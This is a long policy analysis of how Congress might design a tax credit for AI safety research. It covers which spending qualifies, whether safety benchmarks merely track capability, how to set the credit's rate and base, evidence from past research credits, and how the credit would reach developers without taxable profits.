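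Penalties that slow unsafe teams generally work better at middle levels of risk than rewards that speed up safe teams, even when a penalty slows the team imposing it as much as the team it punishes. Rewards help only if they speed up the recipient more than they slow the giver. When the risk is below 33%, however, strong penalties can suppress fast development that would have benefited society, while rewards do not. Han and colleagues therefore favor rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high.

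Jensen and colleagues describe their paper as a study of government taxes and subsidies, but the teams in their model reward and punish one another. Also, only the unsafe team loses its winnings in a disaster. The results are therefore weak evidence for choosing between a tax credit and a tax when the public bears the risk.

### What a designer should check first

A designer should first check whether the money pays for safety work or for compute in general. Existing US research incentives are closer to general aid because they also cover capability research, and enlarging them could raise risk if safety becomes much harder as models improve. A credit for safety work alone is more promising, but only to the extent that officials can exclude other work.

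The next step is to check which developers would benefit from the credit. A credit open to every developer can still subsidize only one. An ordinary credit would help Developer A at once but not Developer B, which has no taxable profits yet. Such modest, one-sided help can push Developer B to cut corners on safety. Making the credit refundable would give both the same support.

The subsidy's designer must also ask what else limits how fast developers move. If nothing does, a forecast of the subsidy's benefits should allow for developers using part of the safety gain to move faster. Gan's range of 26% to 34% is a possible starting point for that allowance, though it comes from an illustrative model. Adding a safety mandate may not solve the problem. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) shows that a badly designed minimum can lower total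 safety, because the developers of base models leave the safety work to the companies that adapt them.

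## Defining which spending qualifies

A discount limited to safety compute can lower risk in cases where a discount on all compute would raise it. To give the narrower discount, Congress needs a definition of safety work that an auditor can apply to a payroll record or a cloud bill.

### Four ways to draw the line

A statute can define qualifying work by its purpose, such as reducing the risk of misuse. This covers methods that nobody has invented yet, but an auditor has to infer the developer's purpose. A list of qualifying activities is more predictable but goes out of date faster. A rule based on types of cost is easy to check against the accounts, but a researcher's salary looks the same whether she makes a model safer or more capable.

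Congress could also require an agency to approve each project before the developer claims the credit. The US credit for rare-disease drugs similarly requires the Food and Drug Administration to designate the drug first. Advance approval gives developers certainty, but they have to disclose their plans and wait, and the agency needs staff who understand the research.

Section 41, the Internal Revenue Code's *Credit for increasing research activities*, combines the first three methods by setting a purpose, listing excluded activities and limiting the types of cost that count. For energy research, the credit also depends on who does the work. Normally, 65% of a payment to an outside contractor counts, but a payment for energy research counts in full if it goes to a university, a federal laboratory or an eligible small business. A safety credit could treat independent evaluators the same way,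 since an auditor can check who received a payment more easily than why the developer made it.

### How the four tests work

The research credit has four tests: the costs must be for domestic research, and that research must seek technological information, aim at a new or improved product or process, and involve experimentation. A firm applies these tests separately to each "business component", meaning a product, process, technique or piece of software that it sells or uses.

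*Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets out the detailed rules. The firm must start out uncertain whether it can build something, how to build it or which design to use. It doesn't have to succeed or discover anything new to the field, which suits safety research. At least 80% of the research activity on a component must be experimentation, and the rest can then count too. If a whole product fails the tests, the firm applies them to the next most significant part. For example, a new filter that blocks questions about weapons might pass even if the chatbot as a whole fails.

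A safety credit should not copy the 80% rule for its test of safety purpose. If every project that was 80% safety work counted in full, up to $100 million of Developer A's $500 million could be capability research.

The research must serve the firm's own products or processes, so a developer that studied a danger purely for the industry's benefit might not qualify. Congress would need to exempt safety research from this requirement.

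Section 41 also excludes routine testing for quality control. In one of the regulation's examples, a manufacturer buys a new paint nozzle, and its tests of whether the nozzle works as specified do not qualify. Rerunning established dangerous-capability tests on each new model looks similar, although inventing a new test could qualify. The exclusion for work after commercial production begins also covers debugging, so a developer that fixes a weakness in a released model would have to argue that it is developing an improved version.

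Meadows (2026) warns in *Section G is Here* that software firms will find it much harder to keep the credit from their 2026 returns onward. Section G is the part of the claim form where firms give information about each business component.

### Wages, rented computers and owned chips

Wages count if they are for doing the research or for directly supervising or supporting it. The IRS's *Qualified research expenses* lets a firm count all of an employee's wages if at least 80% of them are for such work. A contractor's fee counts only if the firm must pay even when the research fails. A bounty that a developer pays only to people who find flaws would therefore not count as contract research.

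Computing costs are harder to classify. Under a 1989 rule, a firm can count payments for a computer toward the R&D credit only if someone else owns and operates it, it is off the firm's premises, and the firm is not its "primary user". The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot* explains that the Treasury wrote the rule for mainframes that many customers shared. The Treasury has never revised it or defined "computer" or "primary user" for this credit.

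A developer that reserves thousands of chips in a cloud company's data center may count as their primary user and so lose the credit. In June 2026, OpenAI asked the Treasury to modernize the rule. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026) supports the request and suggests presuming that a developer is buying a service if the provider owns, runs and maintains the equipment off the developer's premises and bears the risks of ownership.

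Chips that the developer owns are depreciable property, which the law excludes from research supplies. Electricity can count if the research needs an extraordinary amount of it. Some companies may be testing these limits. In *Meta shaved $6 billion off its tax bill with 'experimental' data centers*, Collins (2026) reports that Meta told the IRS its AI data centers were experimental. Collins says there are serious questions about whether they are part of the company's standard operations.

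The rules on which spending qualifies matter more as AI agents do more of the research. Suppose a developer spends $400,000 on safety research and the credit rate is 25%. If the money pays researchers' wages, the credit is worth $100,000. If it pays for AI agents running on the developer's own chips, the credit is worth nothing, even if the agents do the same research. If the agents run on rented servers shared with other customers, the credit could again be worth $100,000.

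A safety credit could avoid this difference by counting metered compute. The developer would multiply the chip-hours it used for safety work by its average cost per chip-hour, including depreciation and electricity but no profit. The developer would still have to identify which jobs were safety work. Gan cites research showing that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running one, but notes that distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder.

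### The 2025 proposal's eight areas

Haykel calls the 2025 proposal's approach expansive. Its eight areas cover most work that people call safety, along with some ordinary product development:

| Area | What the proposal covers | What else might qualify |
|---|---|---|
| AI security | Protection against attacks and unauthorized access | Ordinary corporate cybersecurity |
| AI alignment | Making systems follow human values | Making a chatbot more helpful |
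| AI safety | Robustness and fail-safe mechanisms | Ordinary reliability work |
| Transparency | Ways to interpret and explain models | Tools that speed up debugging |
| AI governance | Oversight frameworks and risk management | Management and legal compliance |
| Data privacy | Methods that preserve privacy | Work that privacy law already requires |
| Fairness | Comparable benefits for all users | Adapting a product for new markets |
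| Human-AI collaboration | Effective ways for people and AI to work together | Designing almost any AI assistant |

Human-AI collaboration is the broadest area, and Congress could drop it without losing much safety research. Congress could also limit the alignment area to research on specific dangers, such as deception or resistance to human control.

Because the list concentrates on research and development, it also does not clearly cover the cost of running established tests before each release, monitoring for misuse or responding to incidents. These activities can protect the public even when they involve no new research. Congress could name a few of them in the statute, starting with tests for dangerous capabilities.

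The proposal's publication condition lets rivals use the research, which strengthens the case for a subsidy, and lets outsiders judge its quality. The condition suits security work less well because a detailed description of a defense can help an attacker. The proposal allows redactions and leaves the publication standards to the agencies that run the credit.

The other condition is a public safety framework. The memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation requires it to cover risk assessment, security, human oversight and incident response, among other subjects. Haykel's version adds commitments to specific actions if a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

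### Safety tests that measure capability

Developers may cite higher scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of model behavior, as evidence that a project was safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such scores simply rise as models become more capable.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation and gave each model one capability score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models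 tend to do worse on safety.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
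| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A developer could raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model. A low correlation shows only that a benchmark measures something other than capability, not that it is a good benchmark.

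The results help with two hard cases, reinforcement learning from human feedback and robustness. Ordinary preference training, which uses ratings of which answer people like better, should not qualify because it mostly makes the product more useful, as the MT-Bench result suggests. Ratings that a developer collects specifically to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests could qualify. Resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with capability, but scores on ANLI, a set of language questions chosen to fool earlier models, had an 81.5% correlation with capability. A statute should therefore name resistance to deliberate attacks rather than robustness in general.

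Interpretability tools are harder to classify because they serve both safety and product development. Ren and colleagues did not test this field, which had no well-established benchmarks. A possible compromise is to adapt a rule from the existing credit. A firm can count 25% of its research spending on some software that serves both internal administration and outside users, if outsiders will account for at least 10% of its use (eCFR). Under a similar rule, a $40 million interpretability tool that serves both safety and product development would contribute $10 million of qualifying spending. It would earn a credit of $2.5 million, compared with $10 million if all the spending counted.

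### Could the law pay only for progress beyond capability?

Ren's method suggests a stricter criterion, under which work would qualify only if it made a model safer than its capability predicts. Suppose the typical safety score across the industry is 40 plus half the capability score. A model with a capability score of 60 should then score 70 on safety. If it scores 76, it is 6 points above the prediction. Next year's model scores 80 on capability and 82 on safety, only 2 points above its prediction of 80. Its safety score rose by 6 points, but the increase in capability predicted a rise of 10.

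Later research shows how much the prediction depends on the choice of models and scoring method. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark that tests whether models can identify unsafe behavior in records of AI agents' actions. The share of harmless records that models correctly identified had a correlation of 0.85 with a general-knowledge test among the first nine models, but only 0.16 among 20. Another R-Judge score, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71. A model that always answered "unsafe" would get a higher headline score on R-Judge than five of the 21 real models tested.

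Benchmarks with the same label can measure different things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked models differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. By contrast, *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures a model's tendency to behave unsafely, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability.

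The criterion also fits a tax credit poorly. It applies to finished models, while a credit pays for projects, including useful ones that fail. Protecting model weights has no effect on a model's benchmark scores. With only a few frontier developers, one unusual model could change the prediction and therefore every developer's tax bill.

Correlations are more useful for deciding which evidence to accept. The agency could publish a list of benchmarks that closely track capability and reject higher scores on them as proof of a safety purpose. For other claims, it could ask the developer to test the same model with and without the new method and report the changes in safety and capability. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers tend to abandon such voluntary norms once a benchmark becomes popular, so the statute would have to require the comparison.

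### Work that the law already requires

The existing research credit can cover work done to comply with a regulation. In one example from the credit's own regulations, a car maker redesigns a hood to meet government fuel-economy rules, and its research qualifies. A safety credit would need an express exclusion to avoid paying for work that developers must do anyway.

The exclusion might cover spending required by three state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and all frontier developers to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, The Paypers reported in November 2026. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.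 The largest developers would therefore have to do little more to meet the 2025 proposal's framework condition.

Excluding all spending that the law requires would go too far. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so any testing they promise there becomes a legal duty. If that testing lost the credit, developers would have a reason to promise less. A narrower exclusion could cover only the costs of writing the framework, filing reports and paying for compulsory audits. The exclusion should apply to each cost only once the corresponding duty takes effect. An audit in 2027 could then qualify, but one in 2028 would not if Illinois law required it by then.

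### Ten items in Developer A's accounts

Suppose Developer A classifies the following $500 million of spending as safety work in its accounts. The table applies section 41's cost rules, adds a safety-purpose test and excludes legally required paperwork.

| Item and cost | Rule | Verdict | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US interpretability researchers, $70 million | Research wages count | $70 million | Some tools may mainly speed up product development |
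| Safety researchers in London, $30 million | Foreign research does not count | Nothing | The benefit to Americans may be the same |
| AI agents doing safety research on A's own chips, $120 million | Depreciable property does not count | Nothing | Some electricity may qualify |
| Reserved cloud servers for safety experiments, $80 million | A must not be the primary user | Unclear | The Treasury has not defined the term |
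| General training on human preferences, $60 million | The purpose must be safety | Nothing | Some ratings may concern dangerous requests |
| US staff building a new filter for weapons requests, $40 million | Experimentation on a new component counts | $40 million | Fixes after release may not qualify |
| Rerunning established danger tests, $25 million | Routine testing does not count | Nothing | Adapting the tests may require real research |
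| Outside experts researching new attacks, $20 million | Contract research counts at 65% | $13 million | Fees that depend on success do not count |
| Guards and standard security software, $45 million | Buying existing products is not experimentation | Nothing | New defenses that A designs might qualify |
| Safety framework and incident reports, $10 million | Legally required paperwork does not count | Nothing | A may do more than the law requires |

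Only $123 million clearly qualifies, which gives a credit of $30.75 million. If the law accepted A's own labels, the credit would be $125 million. Counting the reserved servers would raise the $30.75 million credit to $50.75 million, and also counting the owned chips at their metered cost would raise it to $80.75 million. The treatment of compute can change A's credit by $50 million, which is more than the credit for all the clearly qualifying items.

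## Setting the credit's rate and base, and predicting the extra research

Once Congress has defined safety work, it has to decide how much of that work to subsidize. A volume credit applies to all qualifying expenditure, while an incremental credit applies only to the part above a base amount. If the base is last year's spending, a volume credit would apply to $125 million of Developer A's spending and an incremental credit to $25 million.

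The case for the incremental credit is that A would do most of its safety spending anyway. A spent $400 million last year without a credit, so subsidizing that amount probably produces no additional work. The credit on one more dollar of safety work can change A's plans, and in principle both kinds of credit can pay 25 cents on that dollar. Whether an incremental credit does so depends on how the law sets the base.

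### Why last year's spending is a poor base

If A spends an extra dollar this year, it earns 25 cents of credit. But the dollar also raises next year's base by a dollar, which cuts next year's credit by 25 cents. At a discount rate of 8%, that loss is worth 23.1 cents today, so A gains only 1.9 cents. The 25% credit therefore encourages extra work about as much as a 2% credit would.

The incentive can even be negative. A developer that is below its base this year gets no credit for spending an extra dollar, yet that dollar still raises next year's base. Developers could also profit by shifting spending between years. A developer that spends $500 million every year gets no credit, but one that alternates between $400 million and $600 million gets $50 million every second year for the same total spending.

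Congress weakened the first research credit by tying its base to each firm's own recent spending. The credit, introduced in 1981, paid 25% of spending above the average of the previous three years. An extra dollar of spending therefore raised the base by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years, which at an 8% discount rate reduced the credit on that dollar from 25 cents to about 3.5. Rao (2016), in *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending?*, cites an estimate that the effective rate from 1981 to 1984 averaged less than a tenth of the official one. Rao also matched some firms' tax returns to their public accounts, and 46% of the 68 matched firms faced a negative effective rate in 1981. In 1989 Congress replaced the moving average with a base that did not depend on recent research spending, and none of the matched firms faced a negative rate in the following two years.

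The simpler of today's two general methods uses a moving average again. It pays 14% of a firm's research spending above half its average for the previous three years. An extra dollar of spending earns 14 cents now but raises the firm's later bases, which reduces its later credits and leaves a net gain of about 8 cents. Rao and Simcoe's *Tax Incentives for Research & Development* reports that firms claimed 69% of all qualifying research under this method in 2013.

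### What the 2025 proposal would pay for

The memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation requires a developer's investments to exceed the "previous year's baseline spending", which could mean that the credit covers only the excess. But in Haykel's worked example, the imaginary developer Matrix earns a credit on all $40 million of its research, and the example gives no figure for the previous year. On this reading, a developer that spends more than it did the year before earns the credit on all its research spending.

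Developer A would then get no credit if it spent exactly $400 million, but a $100 million credit if it spent one dollar more. This gives A a strong reason to exceed last year's total, but also a reason not to exceed it by much, because a high total this year is harder to beat next year. Suppose A plans to spend $600 million this year and $500 million next year. It would earn $150 million this year and nothing next year. If it instead spent $549 million and then $551 million, it would earn $275 million over the two years. A would therefore receive an extra $125 million for postponing $51 million of safety work.

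The condition could also penalize efficiency. If computing became cheaper and A did the same experiments for $390 million, it would lose the whole credit. A developer just short of the threshold would be tempted to relabel other costs as safety work. Some Chinese firms relabeled costs near similar thresholds, according to Rao and Simcoe.

Haykel writes that the rule is meant to encourage new investment rather than subsidize what developers already do. The incremental reading fits that aim better, but it gives A only 1.9 cents of credit for an extra dollar of spending. It would also give developers a reason to delay safety work until the final year of the proposed ten-year limit, when an extra dollar would earn the full 25 cents because it would not raise the base for a later year.

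The proposal also leaves open whether the benefit is a true credit or exempt income. Depending on how Congress resolved the two ambiguities, A would receive $125 million, $26.25 million, $25 million or $5.25 million for the same work.

### Better bases

Using a fixed past period for the base solves the main problem. If the base is A's average spending in, say, the two years before anyone proposed the credit, nothing A does now can change it. An extra dollar then earns the full 25 cents, provided A's spending is above the base.

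A fixed base goes out of date. If A starts from a base of $400 million and increases its safety spending by 25% a year, it will spend about $1.22 billion in the fifth year, two-thirds of it above the base. The credit will then cost $205 million, much of it for growth that might have happened anyway. The regular US research credit limits such costs by setting the base at no less than half of current spending. But under that rule, a firm that spends more than twice its original base earns only half the rate on an extra dollar, and A would pass that point in the fourth year.

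Congress could instead raise the base each year by a percentage written into the law. A's spending would still not affect its base, but if the percentage were too high, some developers would fall below their bases and earn nothing for additional work. The regular US credit links the base to a firm's sales, which suits a mature industry better than one where sales can multiply within a year or two.

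A fixed base also favors developers that neglected safety in the past. If a rival spent $100 million in the base period and spends $500 million now, it earns a $100 million credit, while A earns $25 million for the same amount of work. Newcomers have no past spending to use as a base. The US credit handles a similar problem by assuming that a start-up's research was 3% of its sales. Past safety spending would also be hard to establish, because developers did not keep accounts in the categories that a new law would create, and each would benefit from reporting a low figure.

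Some countries, including Japan and Spain, combine the two kinds of credit (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025, *How effective are R&D tax incentives?*). Congress could offer a credit of 5% on all qualifying AI safety spending and another 20% on the part above a fixed base. A would earn $25 million from the first part and $20 million from the second. A developer below its base would still have a small incentive to spend more.

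| Base | Credit for A this year | Value to A of one more dollar of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| None (volume credit) | $125 million | 25 cents |
| Last year's spending | $25 million | 1.9 cents |
| Last year's spending as an entry condition | $125 million | 25 cents, but next year's condition becomes harder to meet |
| Fixed at $400 million | $25 million | 25 cents |
| 5% on everything, 20% more above a fixed $400 million | $45 million | 25 cents |

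Appelt and colleagues note that volume credits are nonetheless the most common design worldwide. Volume credits are easier to understand and administer, and suit firms whose spending is steady. Appelt and colleagues also found that eligible firms were 9 percentage points less likely to claim incremental incentives. This lower take-up matters less for AI safety, because a handful of frontier developers with large tax departments would surely notice a credit of this size.

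### From a lower price to more safety work

To predict how much extra research a credit will produce, economists first calculate the user cost of research. This is what it costs a firm to hold a stock of knowledge for a year, much like rent. In its simplest form,

user cost = (interest rate + depreciation rate) × tax factor

Knowledge depreciates as rivals catch up and methods become obsolete. Rao assumes a 3% interest rate and a 15% depreciation rate. At those rates, $100 worth of knowledge costs $18 a year if the tax factor is 1. A 25% credit lowers the tax factor to 0.75 and the annual cost to $13.50.

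This leaves out the ordinary deduction for research. A dollar of research costs a profitable company 79 cents after the deduction, and a 25% credit would reduce that to 54 cents, a fall of 32%. If the company had to reduce its deduction by the amount of the credit, as under current law, the fall would be 25%. The examples below use 25%.

The elasticity measures how strongly firms respond to a fall in the cost of research. An elasticity of 1 means that research rises by 10% when its cost falls by 10%. Suppose A would spend $400 million without a credit. With an elasticity of 1, a 25% fall in cost would add 25%, or $100 million, so A would spend $500 million and receive $125 million under a volume credit. With an elasticity of 0.3, A would add only 7.5%, or $30 million, and the credit would still cost $107.5 million.

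| Credit | Elasticity | Extra safety work | Cost of the credit | Extra work per dollar of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 1 | $100 million | $125 million | $0.80 |
| Volume | 0.3 | $30 million | $107.5 million | $0.28 |
| Incremental, fixed $400 million base | 1 | $100 million | $25 million | $4.00 |
| Incremental, fixed $400 million base | 0.3 | $30 million | $7.5 million | $4.00 |

The $4.00 figures hold only if the base exactly equals what A would have spent anyway. If A would have spent $450 million without the credit, then at an elasticity of 0.3 the credit would add about $34 million of research and cost $21 million, or $1.61 of added research per dollar of credit. Even an imperfect base therefore yields much more research per public dollar than a volume credit when firms respond weakly.

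Rao and Simcoe point out that a credit may be worthwhile even if it produces less than a dollar of research per dollar of revenue. The money A receives for work it would have done anyway is a transfer from taxpayers to A's owners and doesn't use up engineers' time or chips. The economic loss comes from raising the tax. If each dollar of revenue costs the economy an extra 25 cents and the elasticity is 0.3, each dollar of additional safety work under the volume credit must bring $1.90 of total benefit to justify the policy. The required benefit falls to $1.31 with an elasticity of 1, and to $1.06 with the well-matched fixed base.

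The choice of base also affects the choice of rate. Fornaro (2026), in *The impact of R&D policies*, cites a 2013 Finnish study that found firms kept roughly 60% of the returns to research subsidies, which would imply an ideal rate of 40%. A volume credit should pay less than that if developers respond weakly, but with a good fixed base Congress could afford a rate close to 40%.

### What past research credits achieved

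The evidence on elasticity comes from credits for research in general. Elasticity is hard to measure because a firm's spending often determines its credit rate. Rao and Simcoe imagine a 20% credit on the first $100 of research and nothing above that. Firms that do a lot of research would face the highest cost on an extra dollar, so a simple comparison of firms would make the credit appear to discourage research. The better studies avoid this problem by looking at changes in the law.

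*Do R&D Tax Credits Work?* (Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen, 2002) compared nine rich countries between 1979 and 1997. When the cost of research fell by 10%, research rose by just over 1% in the short run and just under 10% in the long run. If Developer A responded in the same way to a 25% credit, it would add little more than $10 million of research at first and nearly $100 million eventually. This delay matters more for AI than for most industries because the models that need safeguards may change several times while spending adjusts.

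Rao used confidential US tax returns from the research credit's first decade. She took each firm's research spending from two years earlier and calculated the credit rate it would have received under the old and new rules. The difference between the two rates reflects only the change in the law, not the firm's response to it. She estimated an elasticity of about 2. When she kept only firms that reported research in every year, the estimate fell to about 1.2 and was much less precise.

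Two other studies examine a 2008 reform in Britain that raised the company size limit for more generous tax relief. Guceri and Liu (2019) compared newly eligible companies with larger ones, before and after the change. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2023), in *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?*, compared companies just below the new limit with those just above it and found effects on research and patents that lasted up to seven years. Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe (2020) studied a 2004 change in Canada that gave some very small firms a larger credit, payable in cash.

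The broadest study, by Appelt and colleagues, combined research surveys with tax records for about 35,000 firms a year in 19 countries, and used 14 of the countries for its main estimates. The researchers could not pool the confidential records, so they grouped firms by country, industry and size and compared the groups as each country changed its rules. The table also draws on Rao and Simcoe's survey.

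| Study | Firms | Rise in research when its cost falls by 10% | Extra research per dollar of tax relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao | US firms of all sizes, 1980s | 20% | $1.80 |
| Guceri and Liu | About 3,000 British firms | 16% | $1.00 to $1.50 |
| Dechezleprêtre and colleagues | About 5,700 British firms | 41% | $2.30 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | About 7,200 very small Canadian firms | 7% to 46% | not reported |
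| Appelt and colleagues | Small firms (10 to 49 employees) | 13% | $0.60 on average for all sizes |
| Appelt and colleagues | Medium firms (50 to 249 employees) | 10% | |
| Appelt and colleagues | Large firms (250 or more employees) | 3% | |

The two British estimates concern the same reform but differ by a factor of more than two. The gap between small and large firms is more important for AI. Appelt and colleagues could not rule out a zero response from large firms. Their estimate for large firms in research-intensive groups was essentially zero, and allowing more time for adjustment did not clearly increase it. Dutch figures in Rao and Simcoe's survey show a similar gap, with a euro of tax relief producing €3.20 of research at small firms but €0.80 at large ones.

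Most studies of individual firms are misleading about a credit's overall effect because the typical firm in them is small. In Appelt and colleagues' data, large research-intensive firms were 6% of the companies that did research but accounted for more than half of the spending. Frontier developers belong in this group, so the elasticity of 0.3 is a better starting point for Developer A than 1 or 2, and even 0.3 may be too high.

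Small firms probably respond more because they are short of money. Appelt and colleagues found that the effect of firm size was strong for wages and materials but disappeared for machinery and buildings, which lenders can accept as security. The American Economic Association's summary of the second British study also links the large response to companies that had trouble raising finance. A has plenty of cash, but B may be short of it. An ordinary credit would not help B soon, because firms with losses usually have to carry unused credits forward, as Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) show from US tax returns.

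Some large frontier developers are also young, and young firms may respond differently to incentives. Appelt and colleagues estimated an elasticity about 0.5 higher in groups with younger firms, and Ignaszak, Robbins and Sedlacek (2025) found that incentives raise economic growth the most per dollar when they target young firms rather than small ones. Rao, however, found that American firms less than ten years old increased their research at once but later reversed nearly all of the increase. Large firms in her study responded less at first but did not cut back afterward.

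The figure of 0.3 may be too pessimistic for American companies. The main estimates of Appelt and colleagues do not include the United States, and studies of the US credit generally find larger effects, although their data are more than 30 years old. But journals may favor studies that find large effects. According to Fornaro, a 2016 analysis of 52 studies corrected for this bias and found that public support did not displace private research, but that private research responded only weakly.

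### Higher pay instead of more research

All these elasticities measure spending, which can rise without an increase in research. Goolsbee (1998) argued that if the number of scientists and engineers cannot grow quickly, government support may mainly raise their pay. Rao and Simcoe still list this among the main limits of the evidence. Wages made up two-thirds of qualifying research spending in Rao's data. Fornaro cites a study of rich countries in which subsidies raised research spending much more than research employment, which suggests that average pay rose.

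This could be a serious problem for AI safety, where few people have the necessary skills. Arbel calls top AI talent a scarce resource for which companies compete ferociously. Suppose the number of safety researchers rises by only 5% when their pay rises by 10%, and all their employers receive a 25% credit. If employers' demand has an elasticity of 1, pay will rise by about 17% and the amount of work by about 8%. On a $400 million budget that goes entirely to pay, spending will rise by roughly $100 million, but only about a third of that will buy additional work.

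Universities, nonprofits and government testing bodies would not receive the credit, so they would have to match the higher pay or lose people to the developers. Some of the extra safety work at Developer A would then replace work previously done elsewhere, possibly by more independent researchers.

The wage effect should weaken over time. Higher pay attracts people from other fields, and philanthropists already pay to train newcomers. Research output also seems to rise with spending. British companies just below the new size limit filed about 5% more patents than those just above it, so the tax relief did not all go into salaries. If AI agents do more of the research, the shortage of people will matter less and the supply of chips more.

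A safety credit would probably not raise the market price of chips much. If safety researchers at Anthropic used 25% more compute, their share of the company's research compute would rise only from about 6% to 7.5%. Rationing within each company is more likely to limit the credit's effect. If A's product teams can earn $1.50 from chips that cost $1, giving those chips to safety researchers costs A $1.50 in lost earnings. A credit of 25 cents reduces that cost by 17%, not 25%. With an elasticity of 0.3, A would add $20 million of safety work instead of $30 million.

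Officials could check for both problems by asking developers to report researchers' hours and chip-hours along with dollars. If safety spending rose by 25% but hours barely changed, the credit would mostly be raising pay.

### Redirecting a budget instead of enlarging it

Arbel argues that a credit changes where a rich company spends its next dollar. A safety credit could thus work even though large firms respond weakly to research credits, because their research budgets don't have to grow. A general research credit makes all research cheaper, so it can work only by drawing money from outside research. A safety credit also makes safety research cheaper than capability research, and a company can move people between the two more easily than it can expand both. The elasticity for safety work could therefore be well above 0.3.

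Rao's study partly supports this. In the sample that she could match to public accounts, qualifying research rose much more than total research when the credit became more generous. Firms shifted toward the kind of research that the law rewarded, and the shift was stronger among purely domestic firms, so companies bringing foreign research home do not explain it. But the sample had only 203 observations, and some firms may have relabeled their research rather than changed it.

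Even if Arbel is right, the credit changes only close decisions. Suppose a company has a $100 million cluster that would bring it $150 million if used for capability research. If safety research would bring $130 million, a $25 million credit raises the total to $155 million, and the safety researchers get the cluster. If safety research would bring only $110 million, the total is $135 million and the cluster still goes to capability research. When the race between developers makes capability research more valuable, fewer decisions are close, so the same credit redirects fewer resources to safety.

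While A's supply of chips is fixed, redirection would have an advantage over a larger budget, because A would have to take each chip it moves to safety from capability research, which would slow A down a little. The advantage may not last, since A could spend a volume credit on more chips the following year.

A cautious forecast is that Developer A would spend an additional $20 million to $30 million a year on safety. A forecast of $100 million assumes that A would move resources between safety and capability about as readily as small firms expand their research when it becomes cheaper. No study has tested that assumption at a company of A's size. Congress could limit the cost of a wrong forecast by starting with a fixed base, under which the government pays little if A adds little safety spending.

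## Making the credit worth something to developers without taxable profits

A 25% credit lowers the price of safety work by 25% only for a developer that owes enough tax to use it. Developer B will owe no tax for five years, so it could use an ordinary credit only against later tax bills. OpenAI is probably in the same position and Anthropic may be, so an ordinary credit could help two of the most important companies least.

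### How an unused credit loses value

Under current law, a firm can set an unused research credit against the previous year's tax or carry it forward, without interest, for up to 20 years. At a discount rate of 8%, B's $125 million is worth about $85 million today if B uses it after five years, so B in effect gets a 17% credit while A gets the full 25%. A ten-year wait would reduce the value to $58 million, and a developer that fails before making a profit gets nothing.

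The delay costs B more than it saves the government. If the government borrows at 4%, paying $125 million in five years costs it $103 million in today's money. For the same cost it could pay B $103 million now, and B would be $18 million better off.

B may also have to wait longer than five years. Suppose its first profitable year brings $2 billion of taxable income. Past losses can cancel up to 80% of that, leaving $400 million of income and $84 million of tax. Business credits can offset only about 75% of a large company's tax bill, so B could use $63 million that year. By then it would hold $625 million of credits from five years of safety work and would need ten years to use them at that pace.

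A change of ownership can further delay the use of old credits. To stop companies from buying failed firms for their tax losses, the law limits the income that old losses can offset each year to the firm's value times an official interest rate. A similar limit applies to credits. At a rate of 3.5%, the limit would hardly affect a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But if a rival bought a struggling developer for $1 billion, the developer's old credits could offset only the tax on $35 million of income a year, or about $7 million.

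### Why a loss in the accounts is not a tax loss

The accounts a company gives investors follow different rules from its tax return, so it can report a loss and still owe tax, or report a large profit and owe very little.

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The loss includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching program, without which Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Companies can generally deduct donations only up to 10% of their taxable income, so Anthropic's result for tax purposes may be quite different from its operating loss.

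The company's net loss is an even worse guide to its taxable profit. *Anthropic*, a profile by the company research firm Sacra, puts the loss at $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. About $94 billion of this came from changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing instruments, which the company generally cannot deduct. Its operating loss for the same period was only $1.26 billion, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash.

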